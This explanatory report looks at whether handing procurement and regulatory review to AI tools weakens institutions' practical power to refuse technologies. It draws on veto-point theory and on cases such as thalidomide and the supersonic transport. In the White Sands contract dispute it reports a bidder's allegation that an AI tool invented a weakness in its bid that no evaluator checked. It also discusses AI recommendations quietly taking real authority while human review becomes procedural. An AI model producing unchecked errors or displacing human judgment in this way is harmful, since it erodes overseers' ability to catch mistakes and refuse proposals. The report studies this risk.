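# AI in decisions about technology adoption and the loss of society's power to refuse

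## The claim and the terms it uses

Technology adoption is the process by which people and institutions take up existing technologies. Somebody can usually interrupt it. A regulator may withhold approval from a drug, a ministry may choose one computer system over another, a standards committee may insist on a different design, and a legislature may decline to fund a railway. AI systems now do part of the work at many of these stages by summarising and sorting applications, drafting assessments and suggesting outcomes. This report examines the claim that delegating this work weakens society's power to refuse a technology even where no law changes, because officials keep the right to say no but lose the practical means of doing so. The claim is part of a wider set of worries about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions that come to rely on AI.

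### A contract at White Sands

In May 2025 the US Army invited bids to provide engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the military tests munitions, sensors and uncrewed systems. Three companies bid. TRAX International asked for about $420.0 million, and Southwest Range Services, which already held the work, asked for about $449.4 million. TRAX lost and complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders. GAO's decision, *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), sets out the scoring. Both bids earned the top rating for "mission capability", so the comparison depended on the strengths and weaknesses listed under that rating. On management and staffing, Southwest Range had two "significant strengths" and four ordinary ones, while TRAX had one significant strength and two ordinary ones. On continuity of operations, Southwest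 Range had three significant strengths, while TRAX had two ordinary strengths and one weakness. The source selection authority, the official who made the final choice, decided that the difference was worth an extra $29.4 million.

Evaluators wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness for planning to mirror the range's own organisational structure when it reassigned existing staff. TRAX objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the error. GAO still denied the protest, because the selecting official had not relied on the weakness.

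In late July 2026 TRAX took its explanation for the mistake to the US Court of Federal Claims. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports the company's allegation that an AI tool invented the weakness and nobody on the evaluation board checked it. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports the Army's position that the source selection authority used no AI to evaluate the bids. TRAX answers that the Army would not say whether the board had used any, and that the authority "simply adopted" the board's findings. TRAX's explanation is one side's account in a lawsuit. GAO's decision does not mention AI, and people misread bids before AI tools existed.

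Still, agencies do plan to use tools of the kind TRAX describes. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article by the law firm Burr & Forman, quotes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that AI might summarise their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. The notice reserved every final judgment for government personnel. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

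Suppose TRAX is right. A member of the board could have opened the bid and struck out the weakness. The selecting official could have sent the report back or chosen the cheaper bid. GAO could have upheld the protest, and the court can still order a new evaluation. All of them kept their legal power to refuse. But on TRAX's account, the official worked from the board's list, and GAO reviews whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria, without evaluating the proposals afresh. Any refusal after the board's stage depended on someone having read the bid. The error came to light because TRAX knew its own proposal and had a right to complain.

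### Veto points and veto players

A diffusion decision lets an existing technology spread, holds it back or changes its form, as distinct from a decision to invent it. The White Sands award is a borderline case because the Army was choosing a contractor, not a new technology. It is relevant because federal agencies also use source selection, the stage at which officials compare bids and choose a winner, to buy cloud computing, cybersecurity and AI systems.

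A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which somebody can block a proposal. The term owes much to Immergut (1990), *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, a study of why some governments brought medicine under public control although doctors supposedly had the power to stop them anywhere. Immergut compared the lobbying of medical associations in Switzerland, France and Sweden, attributed the differences in their influence to political institutions, and concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". On this view, the power to block a proposal belongs to a stage of a procedure, so a change in the procedure can reduce that power even if the opponents are as numerous and determined as before.

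A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea into a general theory, with a spatial model of how far apart the players' preferences are. Ganghof (2003) explains in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that a party in a coalition government or a second chamber of parliament can be a veto player. At White Sands, the award decision was a veto point and the selecting official was a veto player. TRAX was not a veto player because it could start a review but could not block the award by itself.

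Outright refusal is the most visible use of a veto point, but an official can also delay a proposal until its backers run short of money or patience, ask for information they would rather not produce, or agree on condition that they alter the design. These partial vetoes work because a full one is possible. Giuliano Bonoli, whose comparison of European countries Ganghof discusses, found a similar pattern in pension reform. Reform succeeded everywhere, but governments conceded more where the political system had more veto points, an effect that a count of rejections alone would have missed.

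Ganghof also gives a reason for caution. Britain's government made concessions too, despite its strength, and Bonoli explained them by dividing the British executive into several players. An analyst who is free to divide actors this way can nearly always construct a veto explanation. The claim about AI carries the same risk, because counting every adviser, reviewer and piece of software as a veto player can make it true by definition.

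Veto player theories take actors' preferences as given. Ganghof points out that otherwise no one could tell whether actors accepted a proposal because they lacked power or because they had changed their minds. Advice from an AI system works largely by changing minds, so a fall in the number of refusals could mean either that officials have lost the ability to refuse or that they received good advice about proposals that deserved to pass.

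### Four levels of delegation

Delegation here means giving an AI system part of a decision. It has four levels. At the lowest level, the AI summarises the documents and a person evaluates the summary. At the second, it screens proposals, ranking or removing them before a person looks at them. At the third, it recommends an outcome, such as a rating or a winner, which a person accepts or rejects. At the highest, it decides, and its output takes effect without review, as when a software agent selects and installs a tool. The Special Operations Command notice covers summarising and comes close to recommending, because a list of strengths and weaknesses is nearly a rating.

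The levels measure how much of the decision is formally assigned to the system, which is a poor guide to its influence. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) suggests that agencies start with work it considers lower-risk, such as summarising, and build up to qualitative scoring. But the article's own hypothetical case shows that summaries can also influence a decision. An agency uses a tool to condense twenty technical proposals of several hundred pages each. One bidder later objects that the summaries left out important technical differences buried deep in its proposal, and the evaluators cannot explain why the tool favoured some passages over others. Evaluators can at least see a bad recommendation and argue with it, but they cannot argue with an omission they don't know about.

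Screening has long been a source of power. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws on the administration of imperial China, including the eunuch commissioners whom Tang emperors used to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. The commissioners began as messengers but gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. Because the emperor's attention was limited, their ordering determined which problems he treated as urgent. This is agenda setting, which means choosing which options and facts reach the people who decide.

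An institution can also drift from one level to another without changing its rules. George Mason University warns of evaluations in which officials adopt AI conclusions without meaningful review, and human participation "becomes largely procedural". In such an office the AI in practice makes the decisions, though formally it only recommends.

### Formal and real authority

Well before AI, economists distinguished the right to make a decision from effective control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first formal authority and the second real authority. Its model explains how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when everyone behaves sensibly.

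A principal, say a board of directors, and an agent, say the company's management, can carry out one of several projects or none. At the outset neither knows which projects are good. The principal studies them and learns their value with probability *E*; the agent does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. More study costs more effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If she has learned nothing and the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average that project is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

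*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her effort.

The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *e* is 0.8 and the principal is informed half the time, the agent controls 40 per cent of decisions. If a heavier workload means she is informed only one time in ten, he controls 72 per cent, even though she has the same right to overrule him.

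An uninformed principal accepts the proposal because it is her best option, not because she is lazy. Picking a project blindly risks disaster, and refusing everything gets her nothing. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that make acceptance more likely, including overload, urgency and a rule that several superiors must all agree before they intervene. One of their examples is an outside thesis examiner who gets involved only once the thesis is finished and by then can do little except pass it. A legal veto can likewise survive while its use declines. Acts of Parliament still legally require the British monarch's assent, which no monarch has withheld since 1708.

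*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, adds a complication that the 1997 model lacks. The vendor has already trained the system towards certain values, and the buyer can reword the system's instructions but cannot undo the training. To test how much this matters, Park gave commercial models and two versions of Meta's Llama 20 business scenarios with two options each, then changed the context to see whether the recommendation changed. Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation after the training than before it. In the terms of the model, the vendor helps set α. The experiment covered only the systems' recommendations, so it does not show what managers would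 have done with them.

Niu argues that the pressure comes from the work of checking. Approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it, so dependence on the draft becomes rational and lasts. In Niu's data from several countries for 2016 to 2024, states with greater capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly visible AI failures. Niu reads this as consistent with administrations that absorb their failures out of public view, though capable states might simply have fewer failures. Niu offers the evidence only as a plausibility probe.

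The economic model alone does not support the pessimistic view. When α is close to 1, a principal who loses real authority is little worse off. An AI tool might also raise *E*. An official who reads an accurate summary of twenty bids may know more than one who skims the originals, and would then hold more real authority. Theory cannot settle whether the tool mainly informs the principal or acts as the agent who writes the proposal, because that depends on the workplace.

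### The argument in five premises

To use a veto point, a person or body needs time, knowledge, independence and standing. Time means enough hours to examine the proposal before the deadline. Knowledge means being able to judge the proposal and notice what is missing. Independence means having some view of the matter that does not come from whoever, or whatever, prepared the proposal. Standing means having a recognised right to object, and enough protection that objecting does not end a career.

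AI could affect each of these in either direction, and time is the clearest example. George Mason University expects good tools could free evaluators from paperwork and leave them more time for judgment. But an agency may instead use the time saved to handle more contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, plans an AI-powered procurement platform for as many as 250,000 users. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* reports that one measure of the platform's success will be the number of contracts each officer manages. A senior GSA official wants one officer to handle "a much bigger load".

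Stated in these terms, the claim is an argument with five premises. No known study directly measures the loss of veto points, so each premise needs its own evidence.

1. Veto points have changed the course of technologies. Histories in which a refused technology spread just as far, and in the same form, would count against this, and so would cases in which cost alone would have killed it.
2. They worked because someone had the time, knowledge, independence and standing to refuse. The premise would suffer if hurried, ill-informed or dependent bodies turned out to have refused just as effectively.
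3. AI is entering these decisions. Records showing that institutions confine it to clerical work, or try it and give it up, would be evidence to the contrary.
4. AI weakens one or more of the four conditions. The best counter-evidence would be a controlled comparison in which reviewers with AI stop at least as many bad proposals as reviewers without it, and hold up no more good ones.
5. The loss is harmful and hard to reverse. This fails if most of the lost refusals were mistakes, or if institutions that withdraw the tools soon recover their ability to refuse.

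The idea that the loss would be hard to reverse draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but few people can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and laws have adapted to it, and change has become slow and expensive. Veto points are valuable because they force a decision while change is still easy, but a body that must decide early will sometimes refuse technologies that would have done no harm.

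The dilemma applies to delegation as well. An agency that buys an evaluation tool cannot know at the time whether its staff will still be able to catch the tool's errors in five years. If they cannot, the agency may have fewer evaluators, each handling more contracts, by the time it finds out. This is an inference from the dilemma, not an observed case. An obvious objection is that an agency can switch off software far more easily than a country can dismantle a railway. The objection holds for an agency that has kept enough people who can evaluate bids unaided to handle the number that arrive.

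## How institutions have slowed, reshaped or stopped technologies

The argument's premises are that veto points have changed the course of technologies, and that they worked because someone had the time, knowledge, independence and standing to refuse. Five cases test both premises: thalidomide in the United States, the American supersonic airliner, an Austrian nuclear plant, genetically modified crops in the European Union, and leaded petrol. The first four ended in some form of refusal. Refusal failed in the case of leaded petrol, a poisonous product that a government review allowed back on sale.

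### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency then had 60 days to object. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency as a medical officer in August 1960, described the system in an oral history that the FDA published. A reminder went out on the fifty-ninth day so that somebody would write to the company if there was a concern. Staff worried that a drug would get through because a colleague was "asleep at the switch", and Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

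In September 1960 Kelsey's supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She was the newest person in the office, and they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Kelsey reviewed the clinical evidence, Lee Geismar the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal studies, and all three found problems. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. Geismar, who read German, found mistakes in the translations that Merrell, the American applicant, had supplied. Oyama asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals absorbed it poorly and might have tolerated large doses for that reason alone.

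The FDA could tell a company that its application was incomplete and ask for more information. The agency's historian, John Swann, explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that such a request could reset the 60-day review period, and that Kelsey's requests did so several times. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked.

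A drug that damaged an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, so the FDA asked Merrell what was known about using thalidomide in pregnancy. Merrell had one study, which covered only late pregnancy, and was unwilling to do another. In September 1961 the company brought its own investigators to argue its case. They criticized the FDA until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, which nobody had the data to answer. On 30 November Murray reported that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. By then the FDA had held the drug back through eighteen months of review without issuing a final refusal.

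All four conditions contributed. Kelsey had time because she could restart the review period and because her workload was light. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, while applications at the time of the interview filled 150 or 200. Her knowledge came partly from earlier research on quinine and embryos. She learned of the nerve damage from a journal, independently of the company that wanted approval. She had considerable standing for a newcomer, because the letters went out under her signature and her superiors did not overrule her. Merrell pressed her hard enough that she wrote a memo about it. Warsh (2018) notes that the company had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, ready to sell. Warsh also warns against the popular picture of one woman alone against a corporation, and Kelsey herself called the review a team effort.

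Canada, which had about a tenth of the American population, offers a rough comparison. It allowed thalidomide on sale in 1961, and more than 100 children there were born with injuries from it. The FDA traced about seventeen affected births in the United States, and in roughly half of those the drug had come from overseas. Most of the others resulted from a gap in the law. The FDA could block sales, but a company needed no permission to begin testing a drug on people. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, and the FDA did not find out until after the drug's withdrawal.

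After newspapers reported the story in July 1962, Congress unanimously passed a drug bill that had been stuck for years. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to submit safety evidence before human trials and investigators to obtain patients' consent. According to Global Health NOW, manufacturers also had to prove that a drug worked, whereas the old law had required proof only of safety. Most important for the power to refuse, a new drug now needed the FDA's approval and could no longer reach the market by default when a deadline passed.

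That reversal changed what happened when an overworked reviewer ran out of time. Under the 1938 Act the reviewer lost the chance to refuse the drug, whereas after 1962 the applicant had to wait, as did any patients the drug might have helped.

### Congress and the supersonic transport

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), a faster-than-sound airliner that would compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. He told Congress that three dangers might justify changing or ending the project: insurmountable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept.

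All three happened, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s case history that Princeton University posted online in 2019. The aircraft's design weight grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. The extra air pressure that its boom was expected to produce at the ground at cruising speed rose from under 1.5 pounds per square foot to 2. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already tested public tolerance in 1964, when it subjected Oklahoma City to booms averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

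President Richard Nixon could have ended the programme. He ordered two reviews of it on taking office in 1969. One was highly unfavourable, and the other, from a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon continued the programme anyway, and the White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against the subsidy in March 1969 but was in no position to oppose the project. A year later DuBridge supported the president's decision, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier".

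By law the project would end unless Congress voted to fund it, but legislators kept doing so. Representative Henry Reuss obtained the papers of the first review in time for the 1969 vote, yet the funds passed about as easily as they had in 1966 and 1967. The two senators from Washington State, where Boeing was to build the plane, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending, and few colleagues wanted to oppose them over an issue that voters had hardly noticed.

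Over the next year, people outside the programme drew voters' attention to the SST's noise and cost. William Shurcliff, a physicist, ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in the evenings and at weekends, using only public information. Garwin testified that one SST would make as much noise at the airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another that included the taxes each state would pay. It showed that all but a few states would pay more than they received.

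The House approved funds for the supersonic transport by only 176 votes to 172 in May 1970, and the Senate rejected them by 52 to 41 in December. A compromise kept the project going until March. According to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, the House voted 217 to 204 against further funding on 18 March 1971 and confirmed that decision by 215 to 204 later that day, and the Senate refused by 51 to 46 on 24 March to restore the money. The House voted to revive the funds in May, and Nixon urged the Senate to follow in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*. The Senate struck them out by 58 to 37, according to Voteview. The decision had taken eight years and nearly a billion dollars.

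Independence and knowledge increased between 1969 and 1971, as ordinary legislators gained analysis of the supersonic transport (SST) that they could use and that did not come from the project's sponsors. Congress's legal power did not change. The 1970 election did not create the Senate majority against the plane either. TIME's *How the SST Died* reports that the eleven new senators opposed it by the same margin as the eleven they replaced.

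The case is a weaker test of the first premise than its fame suggests, though. Before the programme began, the Stanford Research Institute had found no economic justification for it. Congress withdrew support largely because it had better uses for the money, and testimony that the plane was premature and barely economic was decisive. Concorde did get funding, but only fourteen of the aircraft entered airline service. An American SST might have failed in the market a few years later, after the government had spent much more on it.

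### A finished reactor in Austria

Builders broke ground for a 732-megawatt nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972 and took four years to complete it. Organised opposition grew only from about 1974, when construction was well under way. By the logic of the Collingridge dilemma, that should have been too late to stop the plant. Austria had already paid for the reactor and trained people to run it.

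Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant but failed to win over members of the opposition People's Party in parliament, and decided to ask the voters. *Before the Referendum*, a history on the plant's own website, explains that he expected them to say yes. The ballot question, which the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie reproduces, asked whether an act that parliament had passed in July 1978 allowing the plant to start up should become law. Without a majority in favour, the reactor would stay idle.

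On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of voters in an Austrian referendum rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant. Turnout was 64 per cent and the margin was about 30,000 votes, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from the House of Austrian History. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. *After the Referendum*, on the same website, puts the cost of building, maintaining and eventually winding up the plant at 14 billion schillings, a little over €1 billion.

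The most important condition here was standing, which Kreisky gave voters by calling the referendum. Without it, they could have punished the government at the next election but could not have stopped the reactor. It is less clear how much voters' knowledge of nuclear power mattered. The People's Party turned against the plant almost overnight, and Kreisky hinted that he would resign if the vote went badly, so some conservatives may have been voting against him. The Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes that this decided the result, citing a poll from the summer of 1980 in which 52.5 per cent still opposed the plant. The poll makes it less likely that the result was merely a product of party politics. But it doesn't show why people voted as they did in 1978, and the margin was so narrow that even a small group could have tipped the vote.

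The refusal also took several years to become final. According to Nonument, the owners kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985, and governments explored ways to start it up. In March 1985 the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended any remaining prospect of reviving the plant.

### Europe's pause on genetically modified crops

The European Union had a moratorium on new genetically modified (GM) crops without passing a law to create it. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one country's authority, and if that authority was favourable, the other member states could object. The European Commission then drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. If they did not support it, the draft went to the Council, where ministers could approve it by a qualified majority or reject it. If the ministers failed to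 act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt its draft, so on paper a deadlock led to approval.

The EU authorised no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they held 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. They still lacked a formal veto, because the Commission could have approved crops when the Council was deadlocked. It chose not to, and applications remained pending for years.

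The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice and caused "undue delay", in breach of the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale. By then approvals had resumed, beginning with imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn, and the labelling and tracing rules were in force. So the five governments got most of what they had asked for, even though the panel found the moratorium unlawful. European farmers have since planted very little GM maize outside Spain and Portugal.

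The five governments had plenty of standing, and the Commission's inaction gave them time. Superior knowledge of the crops does not explain the delay well, because the EU's own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several of the stalled products. The governments' defenders reply that ministers were also deciding whether shoppers should be able to recognise and avoid GM food, a question outside the scientists' remit. That is a fair reason to label GM food, but a weaker reason to delay a particular crop after experts have found no special danger in it.

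### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that stops engines knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors researchers discovered the effect in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Nobody had to approve it, so it could be sold unless someone intervened. In October 1924 the additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made dozens more ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference of industry, labour and public health experts. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales while a committee investigated.

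Cumming had no legal power to ban a fuel. But sales were suspended and the public still remembered the deaths, so a hostile report could have kept leaded petrol off the market, at least for a time. The committee had about seven months, and it examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio. It found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided that the industry followed safety rules. It also warned that years of wider use might produce chronic illness that a short study could not detect, and it asked for continuing research with public funding. Sales resumed that year. The government did not fund the research, and for the next four decades much of the work on leaded petrol's health effects came from a laboratory that the industry financed.

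All four conditions were weak. A few months was too short to reveal harm that builds up over years. Scientists lacked methods for detecting subtle effects, and the committee had studied adult workers, not children. Independence declined after the report, when industry took over the research. The Surgeon General could only advise. Because all four were weak, it is impossible to tell from this case which weakness mattered most. Even a better committee might not have said no on the evidence available in 1925, although critics at the conference warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. The committee's answer was defensible as a provisional one, but treating it as final, with nobody required to review it, was a mistake.

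American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The United States banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, seventy years after the committee's report. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By the time the evidence was strong, refineries and engines had developed around the additive, and governments needed decades to undo a choice they could have reversed quickly in 1925.

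### Refusing, and refusing the right thing

These histories support the first premise, most clearly for thalidomide, where a neighbouring country serves as a comparison. They suggest that the second needs revising. In Austria and the EU, the people who refused did not clearly know more than those who wanted to go ahead, but they had standing and could use it through either a vote or a stalled procedure. That was enough to stop or delay the technology.

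Knowledge and independence affected which technologies people refused. Kelsey received an application for an enema called Lavema at about the same time as the one for thalidomide, and Lavema reached the market. The deadline and legal powers were the same for both products, but the evidence differed, and Kelsey and her colleagues were able to judge it for themselves.

If reliance on AI weakened officials' knowledge and independence but left their standing intact, they might refuse proposals about as often as before but choose less well which ones to refuse, and a count of refusals would show no change. This is an inference from old cases, but it suggests that anyone studying the effect of AI on reviewers should record which proposals reviewers stop as well as how many.

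Defaults also matter, though they do not determine the result. They mainly decide which side has to act. Merrell would have won approval for thalidomide in 1960 if a reviewer had missed a deadline, and a deadlock over GM crops in 1999 was supposed to lead to approval, yet both products stayed off the market for a time. The SST had the opposite default. Boeing's supporters had to assemble a majority every time the money ran out, and they managed to do so for eight years.

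### A survey of abandoned technologies

Five famous cases are weak evidence of how common refusal is, but the legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the work, argues that people underestimate technological restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were never built. Its examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, a planned Soviet computer network called OGAS, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb. In an online comment, Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases and said that many of them needed much further analysis.

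The survey is good evidence that societies sometimes turn down powerful technologies. It cannot show how often, because it collects cases of restraint without counting the comparable technologies that went ahead. Maas points out that the list may also be incomplete, since some abandoned projects left no public record. The survey could therefore make restraint look more or less common than it is.

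A harder problem is that many projects ended for ordinary reasons. Maas acknowledges that some sponsors seem to have given up because they thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Other cases are open to dispute. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the weak batteries of the time would explain much of it. If cost would have ended a project anyway, the case is weak evidence about the power to refuse.

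Some entries also involve no veto point. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, a longer delay than most real refusals have caused, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

A narrower project by AI Impacts, a research group, deals with part of the problem. It looks for technologies that people resisted despite their large benefits, and estimates the value people gave up by doing so. These criteria should exclude projects that failed simply because they were poor investments, but they also make the list much shorter. The group's table of investigated cases has only three entries: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

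### The objection from inevitability

One objection is that somebody will eventually adopt any technology that is useful enough. Refusing it would then change only when or where it is adopted, and losing the power to refuse would matter little to society. Maas describes a version of this view in debates about AI, where people argue that a country or company that holds back will merely leave the technology to less scrupulous rivals.

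Most of the refusals described here were more modest than the permanent abolition the objection assumes. Some only caused delay. The FDA held thalidomide back for about fourteen months before the news arrived from Germany, which was long enough because evidence accumulated elsewhere in the meantime. The same delay would help much less with a technology whose harms take thirty years to appear, as with lead, unless someone used the time to study them.

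Other refusals changed a technology's form. Thalidomide came back in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy under strict rules to prevent use in pregnancy. Supersonic flight may follow a similar course. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States, because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. In June 2026 the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, about a twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City tests. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the proposal was still pending in late August. If the FAA adopts it, the ban will end after half a century, but only for aircraft far quieter than the one Congress rejected, so the refusal will still have reduced the noise for people living under the flight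 paths.

The objection applies most strongly to permanent abandonment. Austria has gone without nuclear power since 1978, but its neighbours built reactors. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that ordinary institutions can hold back a technology for a long time without a world government or a police state, but notes that most of its historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. One of its examples is American nuclear power, which officials projected in 1973 would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict regulation. Slower growth in electricity demand and high construction costs also contributed, but their effects are hard to separate from those of regulation, which itself raised construction costs.

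According to the same essay, innovation tends to cluster in a few places that are hard to rebuild elsewhere, so regulation in one country can hold back a whole field. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy it much more easily. This limits how far the evidence above applies to diffusion decisions, which concern technologies that already exist. Worldwide abandonment is therefore the least likely result of a veto. Delay, local refusal and a change of form are more realistic, and these are also the kinds of influence that a regulator, a buyer or a standards committee exercises most often.

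## What veto points cost and when losing one is a gain

Delaying a technology, keeping it out of one country or changing its form leaves some people worse off, and they are often not the ones who refused it. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century that many refusals are mistakes. If they are right, that would undermine the premise that losing veto points does harm.

### Vetocracy

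The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" for a system in which electoral majorities struggle to make decisions because so many actors can block them. His essay *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) compares how Britain and the United States pass a budget. In Britain, Treasury officials draft the budget on ministers' instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. In the United States, it spends months in congressional committees, and lobbyists can seek concessions at each one.

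A proposal has to pass every veto point, so an opponent needs to win at only one. Even a proposal with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent stages has only about a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten.

Organised groups are best placed to exploit veto points. Fukuyama draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that people with a large stake in a decision, such as banks or corn producers, organise more easily than the many people who each lose a little. The economist Marc Law describes how a rule that keeps out new firms and products raises the profits of companies already in the market.

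Fukuyama uses Oakland harbour as an example of how veto points can delay a project and make it more expensive. In the 1970s the port began planning to dredge the harbour for a new class of larger container ships. It needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, two federal wildlife agencies and their Californian counterparts. Opponents went to court over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic dredged material. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate.

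The journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, finds the same problem in state and local government and even in private companies. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds the FDA to the list. It also distinguishes veto rights, which let somebody stop a beneficial project altogether, from red tape, which regulates how people do something. Each red-tape rule may be good or bad on its merits.

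Fukuyama thinks many government rules protect things that markets neglect, and he does not argue for scrapping them. He would rather strengthen the agencies than leave enforcement to lawsuits. That remedy needs officials who can judge proposals well. If AI weakened that ability while outside groups all kept their right to sue, the system would still be slow and would be worse at choosing which projects to stop.

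### Drugs that arrived late or never

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of a veto point concerns the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that a new drug worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his method, which used earlier trends in the drug market to predict that 41 drugs with new active ingredients would have appeared each year without the law. The law cut that to 16. The number of new American drugs also fell by 54 per cent relative to the number of new British ones.

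The 1962 law was meant to keep some new drugs off the market, so Peltzman needed to know whether the missing drugs had been any good. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before the law, demand for a typical new drug should have dropped as doctors gained experience with it. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on useless drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

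William Wardell, a pharmacologist, studied individual drugs instead. He compared those that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution. The delay in drugs reaching the United States became known as the "drug lag".

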